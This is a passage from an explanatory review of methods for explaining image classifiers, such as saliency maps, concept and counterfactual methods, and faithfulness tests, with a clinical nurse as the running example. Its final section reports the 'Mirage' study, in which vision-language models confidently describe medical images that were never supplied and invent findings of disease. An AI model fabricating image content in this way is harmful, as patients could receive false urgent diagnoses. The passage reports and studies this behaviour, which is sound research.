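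The evidence from users is less clear. Prabhakaran and colleagues showed 43 people only the parts of an image that a method had selected and asked them to name the object. They were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM. When they saw the explanations side by side, they chose MorphoSHAP as the easiest to interpret in 60.1% of trials and Grad-CAM in 15.2%. People can strongly prefer one kind of explanation without recognising more from it. The naming task measures how well the selected parts show the object, and a person may recognise a dog from its ears even if the network relied on something else.

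Prabhakaran and colleagues expect their method to be less effective when a classifier relies mainly on fine texture, since texture has no outline to extract. The method would also fail on the sepia photograph. Covering each shape would slightly lower the score for "retro", so the explanation would list circles and rectangles.

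## What other kinds of explanation can a user be shown?

A saliency map shows which part of an image influenced the classifier's decision, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlights the head, the classifier may have used the colour of the crown, the shape of the bill or a ring around the eye, and the map could look the same in each case. Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning*, argue that such heatmaps are therefore of little value to people who don't know deep learning. In several years of reading radiology and ophthalmology journals and bird guides, they had seen heatmaps used to explain images only in articles about deep learning.

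Experts also describe the parts of an image they point to. One birder whom Pazzani and colleagues interviewed circled the legs, bill, eye, wings and tail of a bird in a photograph and explained what mattered about each. The legs were thicker than a warbler's, the eye ring was broken and the wing bars were weak, so the bird was probably a Bell's vireo. The birder also named the species it is most easily mistaken for and explained how the two differ. The researchers want software to explain images to novices the way experts explain them to apprentices. They propose testing this by asking whether anyone can tell the software's explanations from an expert's.

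Two experiments compared labelled arrows with heatmaps. In the first, 21 expert birdwatchers rated explanations on a seven-point scale. Labelled arrows got a median of 7 for emphasising the right areas and 6.5 for helpfulness, while Grad-CAM heatmaps got 3 and 2. In the second, 336 students who were not birdwatchers learned to tell similar species apart, such as Western and Clark's grebes. After each guess they saw the right answer, either alone, with labelled arrows or with a heatmap. The researchers drew these heatmaps by hand over the same features that the arrows pointed to, so errors by an algorithm could not have affected the results. Even so, learning speed did not differ significantly between students with heatmaps and students with no explanation. Students with arrows needed significantly fewer trials.

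But these students were learning about birds, not about a classifier. Pazzani and colleagues also trained two networks on the same data, varying only the random starting weights. Judging by the Grad-CAM maps, each network used just one of the two marks by which birdwatchers recognise the species, and apparently not the same one. The researchers would show users both marks, which makes sense for someone who wants to recognise the bird. But the nurse who must decide whether to continue the specialists' check needs to know which mark the network uses, because the network may fail when that mark is hidden. An explanation could pass for an expert's without containing any information about the network, so with every alternative to the saliency map, it matters which parts come from the classifier.

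### Similar images and stored parts

One alternative is to show the user similar training images. Software can compare the numbers that a network computes just before the class scores with the same numbers for every training image, then display the closest matches with their labels. If the network recommends referring a patient and the five closest matches to the patient's retina are all diseased eyes, the recommendation is consistent with them. If the matches are two diseased eyes, two healthy ones and a blurred photograph, the nurse has a reason to be careful.

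The distances between images come from the classifier's own calculation, but the matching images play no part in the decision, because an ordinary CNN doesn't use its training images when it classifies a new one. Some software finds similar images with a different model, so the user can't learn anything about the classifier from those matches. With either method, the user has to guess how the images are alike.

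Prototype networks make the comparison part of the decision. During training, such a network learns a set of prototypes, each of which corresponds to a small part of a real training image. When it classifies a new image, it compares every position in its final feature maps with every prototype and keeps the best match for each. In a typical design, the class score is a weighted sum of these matches:

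$$S_c = \sum_j w_j^c \; \max_p \; \mathrm{sim}(z_p, q_j)$$

Here $z_p$ is the list of feature-map values at position $p$, $q_j$ is the list stored for prototype $j$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ increases as the two lists get closer. If the best match to a stored patch of bleeding is 0.9 and that prototype has a weight of 4 for "refer", the match adds 3.6 to the "refer" score. The user sees the stored patch beside the matching patch and can read how much the match added.

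Since these comparisons produce the score, the explanation is not post-hoc. As with CAM, however, a hospital needs a newly trained network, which it then has to test. The network's measure of similarity may also differ from the user's. The nurse may see two red spots where the network has matched the brightness of the tissue around them, so the problem of "where but not what" partly returns.

### Concepts with names

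Concept methods try to supply the missing "what". The best known is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. Suppose a user wants to know whether a network that recognises zebras is sensitive to stripes. She collects pictures of stripes and some random pictures, and runs both sets through the network up to a chosen layer. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of values, and the direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, $v$. The sensitivity of class $c$ to the concept $X$ is

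$$S_{c,X} = \nabla g_c(f(I)) \cdot v$$

where $f(I)$ is the layer's output for image $I$ and $g_c$ is the rest of the network, which turns that output into a score for the class. If the layer had only two values, with a gradient of (2, −1) and a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity would be 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Moving the layer's output slightly towards "stripes" would raise the zebra score.

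TCAV measures the network's sensitivity to a concept that the user chooses. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, point out that users may choose concepts badly and that the range of possible concepts may have no clear limit. The nurse could ask about bleeding and never find out that the network responds to a date stamp, because nobody thought to collect pictures of date stamps. TCAV also doesn't show where in a particular image the concept appears.

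A concept bottleneck network estimates named concepts first, then uses them to choose a class. A retina classifier built this way would estimate whether the eye shows bleeding, swelling and so on, then calculate the diagnosis from those estimates alone. The nurse could check the list against the photograph. As with prototypes, the explanation is part of the calculation, so the hospital needs a new network. Someone usually has to label the training images with concepts as well as classes. The estimate for "bleeding" still comes from an ordinary CNN, which may have learned a shortcut for it.

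Researchers can also extract concepts from a finished network without choosing them in advance. One method, ICE, breaks the network's feature maps down into a few recurring patterns, then fits a linear formula that uses those patterns to approximate the classifier. Mutahar and Miller replace the formula with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the patterns, and report that people found the result easier to interpret. A tree can represent how patterns interact, as in the photograph with two dogs, where either dog is enough for the class. But the tree is a separate model that approximates the classifier, so users need to know how often the two disagree.

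In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) get their concepts by having a language model, GPT-4o, list visual attributes for each class. For golden retrievers, the list included floppy ears and a black nose, but also a friendly expression. The researchers then used a segmentation model, which outlines whatever a phrase describes, to look for each attribute in the images. They discarded attributes that the model found in fewer than 15% of a class's images or that covered too little of the object, which left 3,602 concepts for ImageNet.

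The ConEx software computes a vector for each concept by subtracting the network's average response to patches of other concepts from its average response to patches of this one. In a new image, it marks the region that fits the vector, blanks it out and runs the classifier again. The weight of the concept is the share of the probability that disappears:

$$w = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

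If the probability of "hornbill" falls from 0.8 to 0.6 without the yellow beak, the beak gets a weight of 0.25. The final map combines the concept regions using these weights and layer-wise relevance propagation. For vision transformers, ConEx can only describe what matters for a class in general.

Blanking out a region tests the classifier, but the vocabulary of concepts and the outlines of the training patches come from two other models. If GPT-4o didn't list a cue, no concept represents it, however much the classifier depends on that cue. Elisha and colleagues describe their maps as effective at excluding spurious correlations, which is an advantage only if the classifier excludes them too.

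In the ConEx user study, 58 people saw an image with one concept highlighted and looked for the matching concept among five from the same class. They succeeded 72.13% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58.47% with ACE and 34.32% with MCD, two earlier methods. Participants could select up to three of the five, so these figures aren't directly comparable with a one-in-five guess. The results are good evidence that people can tell what a ConEx concept refers to, but the study didn't measure whether they learned anything about what the classifier would do next.

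### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to be different for the classifier to assign an image to another class. The difference can be shown in pictures. One method looks for regions in a photograph of the other class that would change the classifier's output if they replaced regions of the original. Another uses an image generator to redraw the original, for example as a version of the patient's retina that the classifier labels healthy. The nurse can compare the two pictures and look for what is missing from the redrawn one.

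Anyone can run the classifier on the new picture to confirm that the class changes. But the generator is a separate model and may alter several things at once, so the most noticeable difference between the pictures may not be the one that changed the class.

A user can also be shown a list of the features that would have to change for the classifier to choose a different class. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network that classifies an animal as a goat. For the network to answer "sheep" instead, the image would need to gain wool and lose the beard and horns. The paper calls such a list a fault-line. To find one, the software uses Grad-CAM to pick out influential regions in the training images, groups similar regions into concepts, and uses TCAV to identify the concepts that matter for each of the two classes. It then searches for the smallest set of concepts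 to add and remove that changes the class. The software makes these changes to the values in the last convolutional layer and doesn't produce an altered image, so nobody can check how the classifier would respond to one.

When a classifier has many classes, there are too many pairs to explain them all. CX-ToM therefore holds a dialogue with the user and estimates which comparison would be most informative. If the network labels a photograph "woman" and the user already expects it to recognise people, comparing "woman" with "man" is more useful than comparing it with "deer".

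The researchers tested this on students from a psychology department's participant pool who had no background in computer vision. Each group of 12 studied 25 images with the outputs of VGG-16, and all but one group also saw some kind of explanation. The students then predicted the network's output on eight new images without any help.

| What the group saw during study | Average score |
|---|---|
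| Outputs only | 21.4% |
| Outputs and Grad-CAM maps | 29.2% |
| Outputs and LIME maps | 46.1% |
| Outputs and TCAV | 49.7% |
| Outputs and counterfactual image regions | 50.9% |
| Outputs and fault-lines | 69.1% |
| Outputs and fault-lines chosen through dialogue | 72.1% |

Random guessing would score 6.6%. The fault-lines seem to account for most of the gain, because the dialogue added only three points. However, Akula and colleagues removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they could not find an automatic way to do it, and a clinic would get unedited ones. The groups were also small. The paper reports standard deviations of one to about three percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with a test of eight images, where one answer should shift a person's score by 12.5 points.

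### Sketches and sentences from another model

Some recent systems give explanations in a more familiar form, such as the line drawings produced by *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026). The paper's main example is a concept bottleneck network that recognises facial expressions from muscle movements, such as a raised inner eyebrow. Grad-CAM locates each movement in the photograph, and another network extracts fine lines, including wrinkles. The lines in the important areas become the drawing's first strokes. The software then adjusts the strokes in 1,000 rounds to match the drawing more closely to both the photograph and the name of the predicted class, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text.

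Matching the drawing to the predicted class may make a classifier's mistake more convincing. If the classifier mistakes an angry face for a happy one, the procedure nudges the drawing towards "happy". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the drawing steps go beyond the original prediction, and they call the process rationalisation. They switched off the matching for their other example, skin lesions, but only because CLIP's training had not included medical images.

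In the largest of their studies, 176 people saw pictures of faces for a fraction of a second and named the expression each conveyed. At the shortest exposure, 33 milliseconds, they agreed with the classifier more often after seeing a SketchXplain drawing than after seeing the photograph. At longer exposures, the photograph worked better. Saliency maps did worst, but participants saw them without the photograph underneath, which makes them nearly useless. The researchers note that naming the expression in a picture differs from predicting what the classifier would say, and they did not test whether people could spot the classifier's errors.

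In a smaller study, ten people without clinical training judged skin lesions from photographs with various drawings laid over them. One said the broken lines of a SketchXplain drawing helped confirm an irregular border. Another found such lines took longer to understand than a plain outline.

*LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to write an explanation based on the CNN's internal feature maps. A form of relevance propagation selects the five feature maps that contributed most to the predicted class, and for each one finds other images in which that map mattered most. GPT-4o names what those images have in common. It then receives the original image, the highlighted region and the predicted class, and describes how the pattern relates to the prediction. A last step condenses the five descriptions into a paragraph.

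For a photograph that VGG16 classified as an American chameleon, the written explanation gave "lizards" 40.62% of the credit, elongated shapes 21.35%, green leaves or stems 21.29%, scaly texture 8.60% and round holes (actually the eye) 8.14%. These shares add up to 100%, so they divide the credit among the five chosen feature maps and don't show how much went to all the others. GPT-4o described the leaves as the animal's natural habitat, which makes them sound like sensible evidence, but a user could equally take them as a warning that the network might miss a chameleon on a white wall.

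The network produces the feature maps, regions and percentages, while GPT-4o writes the names and reasons. GPT-4o is given the predicted class before it writes, and it can produce a reason for almost anything. In a photograph that the network classified as a cheeseburger, a feature map that usually responds to rows of wooden sticks responded to the chips. GPT-4o wrote that chips often accompany cheeseburgers. That may be why the network uses them, but the text isn't evidence that it is. Fluent text can also describe things that aren't in the image. The instructions allow GPT-4o to report that a pattern is unrelated to the class and may indicate a fault in the network.

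Kůr and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to rate the texts for eight images. In 75% of ratings, volunteers agreed that the summary helped them understand the prediction, but they found it more helpful than the separate descriptions in only 33%. They called the explanation of the most important feature map useful in 92% of ratings, compared with 56% to 58% for the other four. These ratings record opinions of the text, so a volunteer who found it helpful may still have been unable to predict how the network would classify another image.

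### Do a network's features have names?

LLEXICORP works best if each feature map stands for something that people can name, but many units in a network respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It learns to rewrite the values inside the first network as a sum of a few items from a long list of features:

$$e \approx b + \sum_k z_k\, d_k$$

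Here $e$ is the list of values for one part of an image, $d_k$ is the pattern for feature $k$, $z_k$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. Training keeps most of the $z_k$ at or near zero. Researchers hope that each active feature will have a single meaning, but training includes no check of this with people.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested how well the hope holds in three vision models, none of them a CNN. They divided images into 16 squares and had one model write a caption for each square. A language model read the captions from five images that strongly activated a feature and guessed what the feature stood for. It then used that guess to predict how active the feature would be in each square of ten other images. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

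The researchers tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection. The autoencoders reproduced between 89% and 99% of the variation in the original values, but the average scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. The captions may account for some of the low scores because they lose visual detail. The usual quality measures for autoencoders mostly didn't correlate with this score or with one another, so developers can't rely on them to find features that people will understand.

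Sixteen people did a similar task for two features. Most recognised that one had to do with branches and the other with water, but their predictions of where each feature would be active correlated with its actual activity at only 0.51 and 0.63 on average. Two features are too few to represent the thousands in an autoencoder, but the result shows that someone can label a feature more or less correctly and still be fairly poor at predicting when it will respond.

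### Learning by trying

Users can also change the image and see how the classifier's output changes. Wang and An (2021), in *Explainability via Interactivity?*, built a phone app for this purpose. The user photographs an object, and the app displays the three most probable classes from MobileNet, a CNN trained on everyday objects, with a class activation map for each. The researchers gave the app to 30 design students with little or no experience of machine learning and interviewed three of them.

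One student, whom Wang and An call Sam, wanted to know why the network recognised his smartwatch. The probability it assigned to "digital watch" was 82.3% with the screen on and fell to 29.1% when he dimmed it. When he took the watch off his wrist, the network classified it as a remote control, but when he strapped it to a bottle, the network recognised a watch again. Apparently it relied on the presence of something shaped like an arm. Like a counterfactual explanation, Sam's tests showed how changing the image changed the classification, but they used real photographs instead of generated images, and each result came directly from the classifier.

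The other students' examples show that people can also stop testing too early. The network classified Ada's running shoe as a sandal, and she blamed the two-coloured pattern and the poor light. Both explanations are plausible, but she inferred them from a single result. She would have had to photograph the shoe again in better light to find out. She tested her suitcase more thoroughly, photographing it from several sides. The network recognised the front but called the side a forklift, and she concluded that it "doesn't seem to understand perspective".

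The students enjoyed the app and considered it useful, but three interviews cannot show how well 30 people could predict the network's output afterwards. The method also depends on what users can vary. The nurse can't add or remove bleeding in an eye, but she can photograph a colleague's eye with the room lights on and off, or slightly out of focus, and see whether the output changes. Testing the effect of light would be useful in clinics where the lighting varies.

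Teaching tools such as CNN Explainer offer another kind of hands-on learning. Wang and colleagues designed it after interviewing four instructors and surveying 19 people who had already studied CNNs. They found that a major difficulty was connecting the arithmetic within each layer to the structure of the whole network. In the tool, a learner can click on a feature map, watch the filter slide across the image, and open the formula with the actual numbers filled in. The researchers observed 16 students using the tool and report that it helped them understand how CNNs work. The tool doesn't cover how a network learns its weights.

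Such a tool teaches people about CNNs in general, and some of this knowledge protects against mistakes. Someone who has seen softmax at work knows that a high probability only means a class scored well against the others listed. But general knowledge doesn't reveal what a particular classifier has learned. The two bird networks that Pazzani and colleagues trained differed only in their random starting weights. A student who understood every step of the arithmetic would still have to try each network on pictures of birds to find out which mark it used. Sam, by contrast, knows something about how MobileNet recognises watches, but it may not be true of the next network he uses.

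## Does the explanation show what the network actually used?

A saliency map can be plausible (sensible to the viewer) without being faithful to the network. The difference is easy to miss because a map that closely covers the object looks right. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car driving on a road. If the network recognised the car partly by the road, a faithful map has to highlight the road. But a test that compares the map with a box around the car will count the highlighted road as a mistake.

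Medical studies make similar comparisons. For a network that detects malaria parasites in blood smears, *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (2026) reports how much the maps overlapped with the parasites that annotators marked. On a scale where 1 means identical areas, Grad-CAM averaged 0.79 for one species of parasite and 0.73 for another. The maps from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP (the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP) overlapped with each other by only 0.58 on average. Grad-CAM's match with the annotations shows that it found the parasites, but doesn't establish that the network relied on them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) points out that a map can cover a lesion just because of the structure of the image or the way software prepared it.

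A saliency map that disagrees with experts is just as hard to interpret as one that agrees. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a study of chest X-rays in which seven saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than radiologists. The maps may have misrepresented what the network used, or they may have correctly shown that it relied on something other than the disease.

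There is no reliable record of what a network used to reach a decision, and if there were, explanation maps would be unnecessary. Researchers therefore test a map's faithfulness indirectly. They damage the network and check whether the map changes, or remove the pixels the map highlights and check whether the network's output changes.

### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compute a map for an image using a trained network. They then replace the last layer's weights with random numbers and compute the map again. They repeat this, randomising one more layer each time and working back towards the input, until every layer is random. If the map still looks the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned. In a variation, they randomise only one layer at a time and leave the others as trained.

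In their other test, the researchers shuffle the labels in the training data, so that a handwritten 3 may be labelled 7, and train a network until it gives the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It can do this only by memorising them, and it does no better than chance on new images. If its maps resemble those of a properly trained network, the maps give no information about how images relate to their correct labels.

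Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed the weight test because its maps stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. Its combination with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had used to bring out the stripes on the cat, also failed. For comparison, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

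The integrated gradients map still showed the shape of the photographed bird after several blocks of layers had been randomised. But the signs of its values, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, lost their relation to those in the original map almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) attribute the surviving shape to the method's last step, which multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

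For example, suppose the baseline and the photograph's background are both black, and the bird has a brightness of 0.8. If a scrambled network gives two of the bird's pixels random gradients of 0.3 and −0.2, multiplying by 0.8 gives them credits of 0.24 and −0.16. Every background pixel gets zero, whatever its gradient, so a map that shows only the size of the credits will show a bird. When Kokhlikyan and colleagues left out the multiplication, the maps looked random from the third scrambled layer onwards. They recommend comparing maps with and without it.

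Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the weight test depends on the images. If a photograph contains a single centred object, even an untrained network may respond mostly to that object, so a method could correctly produce similar maps for the trained and untrained networks. To avoid this, they built tasks in which they knew what the network had to use. In one, a picture contained a handwritten digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and separate networks learned to identify the digit or the added shape. In another, each picture combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed the test, producing maps that highlighted the relevant object and differed clearly from those of an untrained network.

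This shows that guided backpropagation does not ignore the network altogether. But it does not show that the method is safe to use on a retina photograph, which also shows one large centred object. If a trained network and a scrambled one give the same map of an eye, the nurse can't tell from the map which network she has. It makes sense to run the test on the network and the kind of images that the clinic will use.

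Yona and Greenfeld also consider the test too weak to choose between methods, and they are right that passing it proves little. Grad-CAM passes, but *CASE* (2025) reports that its maps for a network's two most likely classes often highlight largely the same pixels. This overlap is sometimes correct, as when both classes are kinds of guitar and the maps highlight the fretboard, but maps that are largely the same can't explain why the network preferred one class over the other.

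### Removing the pixels

Prabhakaran and colleagues compared MorphoSHAP with other methods using two tests: insertion, which restores pixels in each map's order of importance, and deletion, which removes them in that order. If a map is faithful, the probability of the predicted class should rise quickly in insertion and fall quickly in deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues, building on earlier work, introduced this pair of tests because neither requires a person to decide what should matter. Their insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image.

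*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes the insertion score as an average, and the deletion score has the same form:

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[s(x^{S})\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is the set of original pixels visible at a given step, $x^S$ is the image at that step, and $s$ is the classifier's output for the original class. The average is the area under the curve that the recorded values form. For an imaginary photograph, the deletion test might give these results:

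| Order of removal | None removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | All removed | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the map | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| At random | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Lower scores are better in the deletion test, and higher scores are better in the insertion test. In this example the map found pixels that mattered, because removing them harmed the classifier's prediction more than removing random pixels did.

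The output may change merely because the altered image looks unlike the training data, the same weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues noted in occlusion. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues mention that restoring an oval region on a plain background may make a classifier output "balloon".

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it in that form.

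"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" describes a test on an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. The test used the worst possible ranking, which placed the 12 useless features above the informative ones. Without retraining the model, removing the useless features quickly lowered accuracy, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 useless features were gone and informative ones were being removed.

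Hooker and colleagues propose removing the highlighted pixels from every training and test image, retraining the classifier, and measuring how much its accuracy falls. By this standard, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking of pixels on all three image collections. Two methods that compute maps for 15 noisy copies of each image did far better than random. One averages the squared values across the maps, and the other takes their variance.

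The problem with retraining is that the score then describes a different network. If the original network used only one of a bird's two distinguishing marks, a retrained network can learn the other when the first is removed, and a faithful map will appear to have missed what mattered. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that the accuracy a retrained network can reach depends on how much information about the class remains in the altered images. The outline of the removed area can itself provide such information, for example when it is shaped like the bird. The poor results are a serious warning about these maps, but they don't show that the maps misreport the original network.

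Poolpol and colleagues could avoid retraining because they tested a vision transformer, which can leave patches of the image out of its calculation. A CNN can't do this because its filters slide over the whole grid. The network sorted breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and was right for only 57% of the test cases. When the researchers blacked out patches, six explanation methods had deletion scores between 0.346 and 0.358, while a random order scored 0.355, so the maps looked worthless. When the network left the patches out instead, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512, so the same maps looked informative.

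A deletion score means little without the score for deleting pixels in random order under the same conditions. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this comparison on WM-811K, a collection of defect patterns on silicon wafers. Lower scores are better, and Grad-CAM did about as well as a random order on two CNNs, scoring 0.486 against 0.498 on one and 0.544 against 0.508 on the other. Its highlighted pixels therefore gave almost no information about the predictions. The test could detect a good map, because attention rollout, a method for transformers, scored 0.221 against 0.480 for a random order.

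### What the credits cannot tell a user

Better tests would not remove every doubt. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods with two properties that sound desirable, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the credits add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. Linearity means that when the output is a sum of separate functions of each pixel, every pixel gets the credit it would get alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

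The problem already appears with a single pixel. Suppose its brightness is 0.6, the baseline is 0, and the output is 0.7 for the image and 0.2 for the baseline. Completeness forces the credit to be 0.5. Now imagine three networks that fit these numbers:

| Network | Output between brightness 0 and 0.6 | Effect of making the pixel slightly brighter | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.7 and keeps rising | Output rises | 0.5 |
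| B | Climbs to 0.9, then falls through 0.7 | Output falls | 0.5 |
| C | Reaches 0.7 early and stays there | None | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only a feature's credit cannot tell which network she has. A positive credit doesn't mean that more of the feature would raise the score, and a credit of zero doesn't mean that the network ignores the feature.

The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs. Suppose a user wants to decide from the credit whether small changes to a pixel affect the output. Sensitivity is the probability that she says yes when they do, and specificity is the probability that she says no when they don't, each taken for the least favourable network. Whatever rule she follows,

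$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 both for catching the pixels that matter and for clearing those that don't, which is already the limit. A rule that always catches at least 90% of the pixels that matter can't guarantee clearing more than 10% of the rest.

Bilodeau and colleagues make two main assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and a black image usually does. The family of possible networks must also be rich enough to behave one way near the image and another way further away, as ordinary ReLU networks are. But the result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that every map misleads, and training might rarely produce networks whose maps do.

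The researchers trained ten CNNs on each of three collections of small images, varied single pixels, and checked whether the credits predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and SHAP came close to random guessing, as did gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover. But a single pixel has very little influence on a CNN, and the experiment didn't test the larger regions that a nurse would ask about. Grad-CAM also falls outside the theorem because its credits don't add up in the required way, but that doesn't make it reliable. In the worked example, its map stayed the same while the score fell from 2 to −1.

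The theorem leaves simpler questions open to reliable answers. The gradient correctly shows the effect of a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, the user can decide exactly what she wants to know and run the classifier many times. Suppose she wants to detect whether changing a feature within a range of size $\delta$ can move the output by at least $\varepsilon$. If the output can't change faster than some limit $L$, then $n$ runs at random values detect the effect with probability of at least

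$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. If the fraction is 0.1, for example, 20 runs detect the effect about 88% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray this way would take roughly 20,000 runs. That is a lot of computing for one question, but the answer comes from the classifier itself.

### When maps disagree or change

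In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared methods on a CNN that classifies photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the superpixels in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. The pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of noisy copies of an image, were practically unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

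LIME and KernelSHAP both hide superpixels and fit a linear formula, so they can make the same mistakes, and their high agreement doesn't confirm their explanations. The two methods with low agreement measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't prove that either is wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement indicates a fault only if the methods use the same output, baseline and way of replacing pixels.

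This is a fair defence of the methods, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose between two maps. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations of predictions from tabular data and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. A nurse with less training in these methods is unlikely to do better.

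Maps also vary from network to network. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compares networks that judge the authenticity of images. Grad-CAM maps of the same image correlated only moderately between networks of different designs, much less than between networks of the same design. Two differing maps could both be faithful if the networks used different parts of the image, as the two bird networks apparently did.

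Differences between maps from the same network are harder to excuse. If the nurse photographs an eye twice and gets the same recommendation, she would expect nearly the same map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) added noise to images without changing the predicted class, and the gradient maps of ordinary networks deteriorated rapidly as the noise increased. People can also deliberately alter an image or a network so that the map misleads while the prediction stays the same.

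Bhusal and colleagues explain the instability with a network of one layer, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $H$ is a smooth function. When the image changes from $x$ to $x'$, the gradient map $\phi$ changes by at most

$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \;\le\; \sup_z |H''(z)| \;\lVert w \rVert^2 \;\lVert x' - x \rVert$$

The term $H''$ measures how sharply the function curves. On a straight slope the gradient is the same everywhere, but on a bumpy surface it can change direction within a short distance even if the height barely changes. A steadier map therefore requires a smoother network.

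The researchers changed how the networks were trained. In adversarial training, software finds the small change to each image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered image. The researchers also added a step that blurs the feature maps in the network's early layers. The resulting networks had gradient maps that were sparser and more stable under noise. Another measure compares the change in a map with the change in the class scores. By that measure, adversarial training made the maps less stable and blurring partly reversed the loss, but ordinary networks still had the most stable gradient maps on all three image collections.

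Bhusal and colleagues showed the maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The students rated the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification" from 1 to 5. The images were small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and clothing pictures from another collection. The accuracy and deletion results below are for CIFAR-10. In this version of the deletion test, a higher score is better.

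| Training | Accuracy | Deletion-test score of gradient maps | Average trust rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 0.20 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.23 | 3.08 |
| Adversarial with blurring | 80.8% | 0.24 | 3.14 |

Trust rose by more than a point while accuracy fell by ten percentage points, and accuracy on the clothing pictures fell by about as much. The specially trained networks resist deliberate attacks much better, but the students could not see that in the maps. Their ratings measure how persuasive the maps were rather than whether the maps showed what the network used. The deletion scores are better evidence of faithfulness, but they improved only slightly. Steadiness alone does not establish faithfulness either, since an edge detector also gives nearly the same picture for two nearly identical photographs.

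### Written findings without an image

A written explanation may have no connection to the image. *Mirage*, a Stanford University study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), tested vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. The researchers asked questions such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, but attached no X-ray. The leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions like those evaluators commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers call such a description a mirage.

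The invented medical findings tended to indicate disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. The common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. If an upload failed without anyone noticing, a patient could receive an urgent diagnosis based on a photograph the model never received.

A model can answer questions about an image correctly without using the image. When Asadi and colleagues withheld the images from six sets of test questions, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, using only the wording of the questions and patterns in how people had composed them. Its explanations were comparable to those of models that can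 process images, and some were indistinguishable from the reference explanations.

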